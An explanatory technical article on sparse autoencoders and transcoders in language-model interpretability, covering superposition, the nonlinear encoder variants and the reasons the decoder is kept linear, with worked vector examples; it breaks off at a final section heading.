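# Linear decoders in sparse autoencoders and transcoders

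## Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts each snapshot of that activity into a short list of active "features", drawn from a dictionary of thousands or even millions, and then rebuilds the snapshot from the list. A transcoder also computes a short list of features, but it takes the input of one step in the larger network's computation and uses the features to predict that step's output. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. In both, the encoder, which turns activity into features, contains a nonlinear step, while the decoder, which turns features back into activity, only scales fixed vectors and adds them up.

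### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position, which changes from layer to layer. The list at one layer and position is an activation vector, x. If x has n entries, it is a point in n-dimensional space, which is why researchers use directions and angles to describe what a network represents.

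Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other positions, and the MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) transforms each position on its own. Neither one replaces the vector it receives; each adds its output to that vector. After L layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out, the vector is

x_L = x_0 + (attention output + MLP output, summed over layers 1 to L),

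where x_0 is the initial embedding of the token. This running sum is the residual stream, and every later sublayer takes its input from it. There is also a normalisation step that rescales the vector on the way into each sublayer. Barez and colleagues leave it out of the formula, on the ground that for a fixed input it is close to an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant.

The MLP sublayer itself has a simple form:

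MLP(x) = W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.

The matrix W_1 maps x to a list of numbers, typically much longer than x. The function σ acts on each number separately, and W_2 maps the result back to the size of x. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The outputs of σ are the neurons.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Some neurons stand for one recognisable thing, but others are "polysemantic", meaning that they activate on several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns rather little from seeing that such a neuron is active.

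One recognisable thing can also be spread over many neurons. The same group looked for a neuron for Arabic script. They checked the 20 texts that activated each neuron most and found Arabic only once, for a single neuron. The network did represent Arabic script, but along a direction in the space of neuron activations. That direction has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, so inspecting the neurons one at a time would have missed it.

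There is even less reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. No function like σ acts on them one by one, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a space as having no privileged basis.

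### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, which need not line up with individual neurons. When several concepts are present, the activation vector is roughly the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

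Elhage and colleagues point out that the linear representation hypothesis requires only the step from concepts to activation vectors to be linear. The concepts themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, since no weighted sum of token embeddings could detect sarcasm, for example. The strong version of the hypothesis applies to all concepts and the weak version to some. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear probes and of steering along single directions as evidence for the weak version, and list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one.

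A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, which looks like a hard limit on how many concepts a layer can hold. It isn't one, if the network can put up with directions that are only nearly perpendicular, because the number of those grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the storing of more features than there are dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. (A feature, in this context, is a property of the input that the network represents.)

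Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to pass five features of varying importance through two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, training gave the two most important features an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, all five got a direction, and the directions formed a pentagon.

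Superposition causes interference, the false signal that one feature produces in the reading of another because their directions overlap. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, the dot product is about 0.31 between neighbours and about −0.81 between non-neighbours. If only one feature is active, with value 1, the readings along the other four directions take these values instead of zero. The overlaps can be far smaller in high dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists among the measures of capacity the Welch bound, a classical lower limit on the largest overlap in a set of unit vectors. For 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, this limit is only 0.03. Sparsity also reduces interference, because features that are rarely active are rarely active together, so their false signals seldom add up.

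How far all this applies to large language models is less certain than the frequent use of the word "superposition" suggests. The usual evidence is polysemantic neurons, but this evidence is weak because such neurons can arise without superposition. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues note that the feature directions still don't overlap in this case.

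Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a single on-off neuron helps predict the next token, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features each indicate a different token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training for prediction favours the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, which seems right.

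### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose the hypotheses do hold, at least roughly. Then each activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large unknown set, and the task is to find the set from many examples of x. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two formulas:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = b + Σ_i z_i d_i

The encoder has a matrix W_enc with one row for each feature, and row i is the encoder vector w_i. The feature activation z_i is the dot product of w_i with x − b, plus a bias, with negative results set to zero. On a typical input, nearly all of the z_i are zero.

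The second formula is the linear decoder. Feature i has a fixed decoder vector d_i, and the output x̂ is the sum of these vectors, each scaled by its activation, plus the constant vector b. (Because of b the map is strictly affine, but everyone says linear.) The same b appears in the encoder, so the autoencoder in effect works on deviations from a typical activation vector. What the output misses is the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. By definition, then,

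x = b + Σ_i z_i d_i + e

holds exactly, for every input, however good or bad the autoencoder is.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small on average over a large set of activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term is the squared length of e, which is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total feature activation, so minimizing it pushes activations to zero. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the first term. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

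The aim is to have few nonzero activations, but their count does not change under small changes to the weights, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. The training penalty therefore uses the size of the activations instead. However, training could halve this penalty without increasing sparsity by halving every z_i and doubling every d_i, which leaves the output unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding every d_i at length 1.

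*Towards Monosemanticity* trained autoencoders on the neuron activations of a one-layer transformer. Each input x was a vector of 512 activations, and the training set contained 8 billion of these vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the paper's detailed analysis concerns a run with 4,096. Other researchers apply the same method to the residual stream or to the output of a sublayer.

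The autoencoder's output is linear in the feature activations but not in the input. For example, if feature i has an encoder bias of −1 and w_i·(x − b) is 0.8 on some input, the total is negative, so z_i is zero and the feature contributes nothing. Doubling x − b raises the dot product to 1.6 and z_i to 0.6, so the contribution goes from zero to 0.6 d_i instead of doubling. If z_i is instead doubled directly while the input stays fixed, feature i's contribution to the output doubles exactly, whatever the other features are doing.

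The later gated, JumpReLU and top-k autoencoders that Barez and colleagues describe change the formula for z or the way training enforces sparsity, but they keep the same sum over d_i.

In the superposition hypothesis, a feature is something the network represents, but in an autoencoder it is an index i with two vectors attached, which training produced because it lowered the loss. The loss has no term for human meaning or for what the larger network does with x. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. From here on, "feature" means a unit of a trained autoencoder or transcoder, whether or not it matches anything the model uses.

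### The transcoder

An autoencoder for the MLP's output can list what is in that output, but it holds no information about how the MLP produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore changed the target. Their transcoder receives the MLP's input x and has to predict MLP(x):

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = b + Σ_i z_i d_i

The loss is ‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|, and the error e is now MLP(x) minus the output. The encoder no longer subtracts b from x, because b now represents a typical MLP output. This doesn't limit what the encoder can compute, since subtracting a constant vector from x only shifts the encoder's biases, which are learned in training anyway. Everything else is unchanged.

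A transcoder is itself an MLP, with ReLU as its σ, many more hidden neurons than the original MLP, and a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. It can replace the original sublayer while the rest of the model runs as before. Its encoder vectors act on the residual stream and its decoder vectors add to it, so one can compare the decoder vector of an early feature directly with the encoder vector of a later one. Transcoders were built mainly to make this comparison possible.

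### Other meanings of "decoder"

The "decoder" in "decoder-only transformer" is unrelated to dictionaries of features. A decoder-only transformer is a language model, such as GPT-2, that produces text one token at a time. The name comes from the original transformer, a translation system with an encoder and a decoder. Decoder-only models keep just the decoder.

In neuroscience, and in much of the theory of superposition, "linear decoder" has another meaning. It is a linear map that reads the value of a variable out of a vector of activations, which interpretability researchers usually call a linear probe. Shi and colleagues use the term this way. Their encoder maps feature values to the hidden vector, and their decoder recovers the values from it, which reverses the autoencoder terminology. Under their definitions, the ReLU encoder of a sparse autoencoder is a nonlinear decoder. So when they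 report that linear decoders do badly under superposition, the result applies to the step from x to z and is not an objection to writing the output as a sum of d_i.

### From sparse coding to language models

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images down into sparse sums of learned patterns and found, as Barez and colleagues recount, a surprising match with the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. Meanwhile, researchers in signal processing were writing signals as sums of a few elements from a dictionary with more elements than dimensions. Conventional methods search for new coefficients for every input, which is too slow for the billions of vectors a language model produces. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a single trained encoder to predict the coefficients. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues prompted several groups to try this approach. Lee Sharkey,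 Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published a report in 2022. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported features that were easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. *Towards Monosemanticity* followed in October of that year, and in it Bricken and colleagues describe their autoencoder as similar to the one in the 2022 report. By 2024, according to Shu and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In the same year, Dunefsky and colleagues studied transcoders, which others had proposed but not explored.

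The combination of a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder was there from the start. Sparse coding also reconstructs its input as a weighted sum of dictionary elements, and the difficulty lies in finding the coefficients. The definition of an autoencoder doesn't require this design. The encoder could omit its ReLU, and the decoder could include one or have several layers. What does the encoder's nonlinearity do that a matrix alone could not, and what do researchers gain by keeping the decoder linear?

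## Why the encoder is nonlinear

If the decoder vectors are known and correct, the encoder has to solve x = Σ_i z_i d_i for z (with b set to zero for brevity). This system has one equation for each entry of x and one unknown for each feature. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small in O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt's *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), that is 768 equations and 16,896 unknowns. A linear system with more unknowns than equations has either no solution or infinitely many, so x alone does not determine z. Recovering z is feasible only because few of the z_i are nonzero. In signal processing, this is called sparse recovery, and it is the central problem of compressed sensing.

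*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A concept is linearly represented if it adds a fixed direction to x, and linearly accessible if a linear map can recover its value from x. Under superposition, a concept can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, the paper estimates that nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear methods about 20,000, while a typical hidden size is 4,096. These estimates are rough because they come from scaling formulas with the unknown constants set to 1 (for example, 100 × ln 10,000 is 921). But the number of dimensions linear methods need grows almost with the square of the number of active concepts, while the number nonlinear methods need grows only roughly in proportion to it.

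### Three vectors in a plane

A very small case of superposition already shows the problem. Take three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), d_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two is −1/2, and the three add up to zero.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1, so x = d_1. The standard linear choice is the minimum-norm encoder, which returns the shortest z that reproduces x. Here that encoder is z_i = (2/3) d_i·x, which gives z = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). This code reconstructs x perfectly, since (2/3) d_1 − (1/3)(d_2 + d_3) = d_1, but it has three nonzero entries when only one feature is active.

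No other matrix can return (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for the three vectors either. The vectors sum to zero, so their outputs under a linear map must also sum to zero, but these outputs sum to (1, 1, 1).

Now take the plain dot products d_i·x and apply ReLU. For x = d_1 the dot products are (1, −1/2, −1/2), and the result is (1, 0, 0), which is correct. All the interference is negative here, so ReLU removes it. (Small positive interference, as between neighbours in the pentagon, needs a negative bias as well.)

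For x = d_1 + d_2 the dot products are (1/2, 1/2, −1), and ReLU returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). These are the right features at half their true values, because each lowers the other's dot product by 1/2. Doubling the encoder vectors would correct this case, but the previous case would then incorrectly give (2, 0, 0). Unequal activations cause worse errors. For x = d_1 + 3d_2 the dot products are (−0.5, 2.5, −2), so the encoder returns (0, 2.5, 0) and misses feature 1.

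No choice of encoder vectors and biases avoids this. Feature 1 must equal 1 on d_1, d_1 + d_2 and d_1 + d_3, so w_1·d_2 and w_1·d_3 must both be zero. Since d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0, w_1·d_1 is also zero, and the bias must be 1. But then feature 1 also equals 1 on d_2, where it should be 0.

O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version using matrix rank. If there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together, one linear map followed by ReLU cannot recover every sparse code, even where recovery is possible in principle. This is a worst-case result about exact recovery. Earlier theorems they discuss show that a single layer can find the active features with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the right dictionary.

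In the plane, one more encoder layer is enough to compute the correct z_1. Let u be the vector with u·d_1 = 1 and u·d_2 = 0, and let v be the vector with v·d_1 = 1 and v·d_3 = 0. The correct z_1 is the largest of 0, u·x and v·x. A single ReLU can compare one dot product with zero, but finding the largest of all three values takes two layers.

### When a sparse code is unique

Calling a code "correct" assumes that x has only one sparse code. Classically, x has at most one code with k or fewer active features if the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of decoder vectors that are linearly dependent, is greater than 2k. If two different codes of this kind produced the same x, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and the decoder vectors weighted by those entries would sum to zero. Some set of 2k or fewer decoder vectors would then be linearly dependent, which contradicts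 the condition on the spark.

In the example, any two vectors are independent but all three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. With one active feature, the condition is 3 > 2, which holds. With two, it is 3 > 4, which fails. Since d_1 + d_2 = −d_3, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same x, and the second is sparser. But a ReLU encoder never outputs negative activations, and excluding them restores uniqueness here. All codes for a given x differ by multiples of (1, 1, 1), so exactly one has no negative entries and at least one zero.

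In high dimensions the spark condition is easy to meet. Vectors in general position in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, which guarantees a unique code for up to 384 active features, and the GPT-2 autoencoder of O'Neill and colleagues averages about 36 active features. With noise the condition is too weak, because when vectors are nearly dependent, different sparse codes can give outputs too similar to tell apart. Theorems about noisy data usually require instead that the dictionary roughly preserve the lengths of sparse codes. Finding the code is harder than guaranteeing that there is only one. Bricken and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

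### What the encoders do to a pre-activation

The common encoders all begin with a linear step that gives each feature a pre-activation v_i = w_i·x + bias. They differ in the nonlinear function they apply to these pre-activations.

ReLU keeps v_i if it is positive. The L1 penalty usually used with it favours an encoder that underestimates feature activations, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose only one feature is present, with true activation a and a decoder vector of length 1. If the encoder outputs z for that feature, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2.

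Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute shrinkage to the encoder both determining which features are active and estimating how strongly. The L1 penalty is necessary for the first task but only distorts the second. Their gated encoder therefore computes two numbers per feature. A feature is on if its gate value is positive, and a separate ReLU unit sets how strongly it activates. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, and an extra loss term requires the gate values to give a decent reconstruction too, so that they track features that matter. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active features as standard ones for a comparable reconstruction, and the shrinkage disappeared. Blinded raters found the two kinds of autoencoder about equally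 interpretable.

The gate and the size estimate share one encoder vector, up to a scale factor, to save parameters. This makes the gated encoder mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, which passes v_i unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ_i and otherwise returns zero. A ReLU encoder with a lower bias would also remove small values, but it would subtract the same amount from the large ones. JumpReLU autoencoders learn θ_i directly, and their penalty counts active features instead of adding up their sizes. Because this count has no useful gradient, training uses an approximate one.

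A TopK encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps the mk largest pre-activations across a batch of m inputs, so one input can have more than k active features and another fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.

| Encoder | Rule | Output for v = (0.9, 0.6, 0.2, −0.4) | Region where a feature is active |
|---|---|---|---|
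| ReLU | keep positive values | (0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0) | half-space |
| JumpReLU, or gated with shared vectors | keep values above θ_i (here 0.5) | (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) | half-space |
| TopK | keep the k largest (here k = 1) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | wedges |
| BatchTopK | keep the mk largest in the batch (here k = 1, m = 2, and the other input has no value above 0.3) | (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) | half-space, once the threshold is fixed |

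The last column matters because it limits which concepts a feature can match. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives it for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK feature is active where its reading is among the k largest, which suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of features on every input, as if all concepts had the same number of dimensions. The paper's analysis does not include BatchTopK, but BatchTopK with a fixed threshold is a JumpReLU encoder, so the half-space argument also applies to it.

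*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), the group's summary of its work, describes tests of these assumptions on artificial clusters of points built to violate them. ReLU and JumpReLU features were poor at detecting a cluster that no straight line separates from its neighbours. TopK reconstructed clusters badly if they had more dimensions than k. The group's encoder, SpaDE, uses distances to learned points instead of dot products and handled both cases. Similar failures appeared in an image model and a small language model trained on formal languages, though both are very different from a large language model.

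A concept can violate the half-space assumption even if its representation is perfectly linear. In the three-vector example, feature 1 should be active whenever x is a positive multiple of d_1 plus some amount of d_2 or of d_3. These points fill a 240-degree sector, but the ReLU feature is active only on a half-plane, which covers 180 degrees. For example, it is inactive at d_1 + 3d_2, where it should be active.

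### The amortisation gap

The alternative to one quick pass is to fix the decoder vectors and minimise the training loss over the code z separately for each x. Typical solvers repeatedly compute the dot products of the decoder vectors with the part of x that z leaves unexplained, add them to z, and set z's negative entries to zero.

Without the L1 penalty, the first step on x = d_1 + d_2 gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), as the ReLU encoder does. Half of x is still unexplained, so the second step gives (0.75, 0.75, 0), the third gives (0.875, 0.875, 0), and the code approaches (1, 1, 0). On x = d_1 + 3d_2, the second step recovers the missing feature, giving (0.75, 2.5, 0), and further steps lead to (1, 3, 0).

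Researchers call the trained encoder's single pass "amortised" inference. The amortisation gap is the loss from using the encoder instead of an optimiser. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that this gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation vector.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap between one-layer and more complex encoders on artificial data with 16 features, 3 of them active at a time, in 8 dimensions. Their score is the average correlation between true and recovered activations, where 1 is perfect. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, the one-layer encoder scored about 0.1 lower than an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. In another experiment, they supplied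 the true decoder vectors, so only the activations had to be found. The encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder, and optimising the activations separately for each input scored highest.

Real autoencoders have to learn the decoder vectors too, and per-input optimisation with those learned vectors scored only about as well as the ordinary encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same in a harder test. They withheld certain combinations of features from training and then asked for a prediction that depended on one feature. With the true dictionary, an iterative solver was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations, with as many as 10,000 features. The same solver barely improved on the encoder when it used the dictionary that the autoencoder had learned, because many of the decoder vectors pointed in the wrong directions.

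They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. The encoder may also be part of the problem, since it is trained together with the decoder and poor codes can lead the decoder to learn a poor dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues got dictionaries about 10% better by using sparse coding or an encoder with a hidden layer during training. But the encoder doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that dictionary learning with the iterative solver also failed with 5,000 features.

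The measured difference is small on language models. For Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on the codes for eight text datasets had an average accuracy of 95.8% when the codes came from the iterative solver and a dictionary learned alongside it, and 94.6% when they came from a TopK autoencoder. Classifiers trained on the raw activation vectors averaged 95.6%. These datasets do not withhold combinations of concepts, so they do not test the case in which the solver should help most.

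*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an intermediate approach, an encoder that applies the same learned step five times. Each step multiplies the previous code by a matrix, adds a term computed from x that is the same at every step, and keeps the k entries with the largest magnitude. The matrix lets the encoder use features already in the code to correct the values of the others, which a single pass cannot do.

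### Matching pursuit

The MP-SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds a different solver, matching pursuit, into the encoder. Matching pursuit finds features one at a time. It starts with x as the remainder, selects the decoder vector whose dot product with the remainder is largest, uses that dot product as the feature's activation, and subtracts the feature's contribution from the remainder. It then repeats these steps with the new remainder. For unit vectors, each new remainder is perpendicular to the decoder vector just used.

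For x = d_1 + d_2, features 1 and 2 tie with dot products of 0.5. If the encoder selects feature 1, the remainder is 0.5d_1 + d_2, whose dot product with d_2 is 0.75, so the code after two steps is (0.5, 0.75, 0). A third step selects feature 1 and raises its coefficient to 0.875, and the code again approaches (1, 1, 0).

Each step is a linear reading of the remainder, but the remainder depends on the earlier selections, so it is a nonlinear function of x. Later steps can therefore find features that no fixed linear reading of x would detect. Costa and colleagues had hierarchical concepts in mind, such as a general category and its subtypes, where directions at different levels are perpendicular but directions at the same level may overlap. In synthetic data of this kind, MP-SAE recovered the relations within and between levels, and the standard autoencoders did not. One can also choose the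 number of steps after training, and adding steps never increases the reconstruction error.

But better reconstruction has not reliably produced better features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that on Gemma-2-2B, MP-SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than one-pass autoencoders but did worse at sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to identify a known concept. The MP-SAEs also took much longer to train.

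### Can an encoder be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical solvers before settling on the one-layer encoder. They chose it partly because it needs less compute and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong". Such methods could recover features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model cannot access, since the model does not solve an NP-hard problem between layers. A one-layer encoder closely resembles the model's MLP layers, so its ability to extract features should be similar to theirs.

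For example, with the three vectors above, an iterative solver assigns feature 1 an activation of 1 on x = d_1 + 3d_2. A neuron in the next MLP with input weights d_1 and no bias receives −0.5 and outputs zero, as if the feature were absent. But a neuron with the weights u from above responds, and two successive layers can compute z_1 exactly. Language models have many layers, and O'Neill and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a one-layer encoder is too restrictive.

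They also compared three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, one with a single layer, one with a hidden layer, and an iterative solver that took 100 steps per batch. For 500 random features from each, GPT-4o wrote an explanation based on the texts that activated the feature most. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The median F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the other two.

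This is good evidence that a somewhat stronger encoder need not produce stranger features. It is weaker evidence about the strongest encoder, because the group had not tuned the iterative solver well. It also doesn't really address access, since a feature can be easy to describe and still play no part in the model's computation. Interventions on the model test this more directly. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Sun and colleagues (2026) generally got higher intervention scores on Pythia-160M when they replaced the single pass with partly or fully iterative inference. One small model is limited evidence, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if the worry were correct.

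### Two vectors for each feature

Cunningham and colleagues (2023) forced each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to be equal, while Bricken and colleagues let them differ. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the transcoder paper, defended the second choice in his *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He argued that the decoder vector represents the feature, while the encoder vector detects it and so has to avoid responding to other features whose directions overlap with that feature's direction.

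For example, suppose two features have decoder vectors 30 degrees apart. If w_1 equals d_1, feature 2 produces a false reading of 0.87 times its activation. To cancel this completely, w_1 must be perpendicular to d_2, which puts it 60 degrees from d_1, at a cosine similarity of 0.5. If all decoder vectors were perpendicular to each other, w_1 = d_1 would cause no interference and there would be no reason to choose anything else, but in superposition they can't all be perpendicular.

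Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the MLP activations of a one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. The median excludes the roughly 60% of features that were almost never active. He also mentions a bug that let the lengths of the decoder vectors drift and may have affected other results. Still, a similarity of 0.5 is far above what unrelated vectors would give in 2,048 dimensions, and clearly below 1.

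The best detector also depends on which features tend to occur together. If feature 1 often appears with feature 2 and never with feature 3, training tends to make w_1 perpendicular to d_2 but does little to correct for d_3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute failures on new combinations of features partly to encoders that fit the combinations seen in training. The decoder vector is easier to interpret because it is the change in x that comes with one more unit of the feature, so it is usually the one used for steering. In a transcoder, there is no reason to expect the two vectors to be similar, since the encoder vector applies to the MLP's input and the decoder vector to its output.

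## Why the decoder is linear

Superposition requires the encoder to be nonlinear, but nothing similar requires the decoder to be linear. A decoder with several hidden layers would probably reconstruct x more accurately from the same number of active features. Researchers still use a sum of fixed vectors, for four reasons. These reasons rest on different premises, so one can reject some and accept others.

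### The decoder as a hypothesis

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) explains that an autoencoder's decoder contains a hypothesis about how a network builds activation vectors out of concepts, while the encoder contains an assumption about where in activation space each concept appears. With a sparse z, the linear representation hypothesis is x = Σ_i z_i d_i, which is the linear decoder's formula without b and e. Testing whether activation vectors are sparse sums of directions therefore requires this decoder. A decoder with hidden layers would test the much weaker claim that activation vectors are some function of a few numbers.

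The argument assumes that the hypothesis is plausible enough to test. Bricken and colleagues mention the encouraging case of a GPT model trained on Othello games. Li and colleagues had found that the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly, but Nanda and colleagues then showed that the representation is linear if one describes each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write that they know of no variable with a causal role that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although some linear features need more than one dimension. The clear nonlinear case they cite comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences.

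The main problem with this argument is that training an autoencoder is a weak test of the hypothesis. A large enough dictionary fits almost anything, including a circle of points. With 36 evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, less than 1% of the points' squared length is left unexplained. Dooms and colleagues warn that the features then reflect the assumption built into the autoencoder instead of the structure of the data. A bad fit with a reasonable number of features would count against the hypothesis, but a good fit is only weak evidence for it. The features' effects in the model are better evidence, and Bricken and colleagues can use them as an independent check because the training loss doesn't measure them.

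The superposition hypothesis might be useful even if it is false. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Tom Henighan compares it with caloric theory, which treated heat as a self-repelling substance. Caloric theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it to derive the cycle that still underlies the theory of heat engines.

### How later sublayers read the residual stream

The second reason comes from the architecture of the transformer. Attention and MLP sublayers start by multiplying their input by a matrix W. If x is a point in the residual stream, and if we ignore normalisation for now, the result is

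W x = W b + Σ_i z_i W d_i + W e.

The vector W d_i depends only on the weights, so one can compute it without running the model. On every input, feature i's direct effect through W is this vector scaled by z_i. With a nonlinear decoder g, the corresponding term is W g(z), which in general cannot be divided uniquely among the features.

The MLP also writes to the residual stream in this form. Apart from a constant, its output is a sum of fixed vectors (the columns of W_2), each scaled by the output of one neuron, so an MLP already has a linear decoder, with neurons in place of features. Attention differs because the vectors it sums depend on the text at other positions.

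Normalisation is the best objection to this argument. Before a sublayer applies W, the model typically divides x by the standard deviation of its entries (after subtracting their mean, which is a linear step). Feature i then contributes z_i W d_i divided by this standard deviation, which depends on all the features. The direction of the contribution is still fixed, but its size halves if another feature doubles the standard deviation, even if z_i stays the same. Anthropic reports that normalisation makes circuit analysis and attribution harder, and that its researchers have put significant effort into trying to remove it.

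With a linear decoder, features have fixed direct effects only up to the first nonlinear step in the component that reads them. After that, the features interact. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1, and two features each contribute 0.6 to its input. Neither feature activates the neuron alone, but together they give it an output of 0.2.

### Studying one feature at a time

In a linear decoder, each additional unit of feature i always adds the same vector, d_i, to the output, so d_i describes everything the feature does to that output. This makes it easier to check whether a feature's effects are consistent with the situations in which it is active, a condition Bricken and colleagues set for a good decomposition.

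Suppose that the decoder also contained a term z_1 z_2 p, where p is another fixed vector. One more unit of feature 1 would then add d_1 + z_2 p, so its effect would depend on feature 2. Some proposed decoders, such as PolySAE, do include products of features. The 16,896 features of the GPT-2 Small autoencoder form about 143 million pairs, and each pair could have such a term. A decoder with several hidden layers could make the effect of a feature depend on any combination of the others.

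But a feature's meaning can vary even though its decoder vector is fixed. Dooms and colleagues argue that the meaning depends on which other features are active, and that studying features separately hides this. One of their examples is absorption, in which a specific feature partly replaces a general one. Suppose the model represents "city" and "Paris" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and x is their sum whenever the text mentions Paris. If the autoencoder has a feature for each direction, both have activation 1 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single feature along the sum needs an activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.4λ. Training therefore favours a Paris feature that includes the city direction, and the general feature comes to mean "city other than Paris", an exception that can't be seen from its decoder vector alone.

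The linear decoder guarantees that the features' contributions to the output add up, but it does not guarantee that explanations of the features do. Another kind of decoder also has convenient algebra. Dooms and colleagues use quadratic features, whose coefficients one can add and compare from the weights, without running the model on any data.

### A decoder that hides the work

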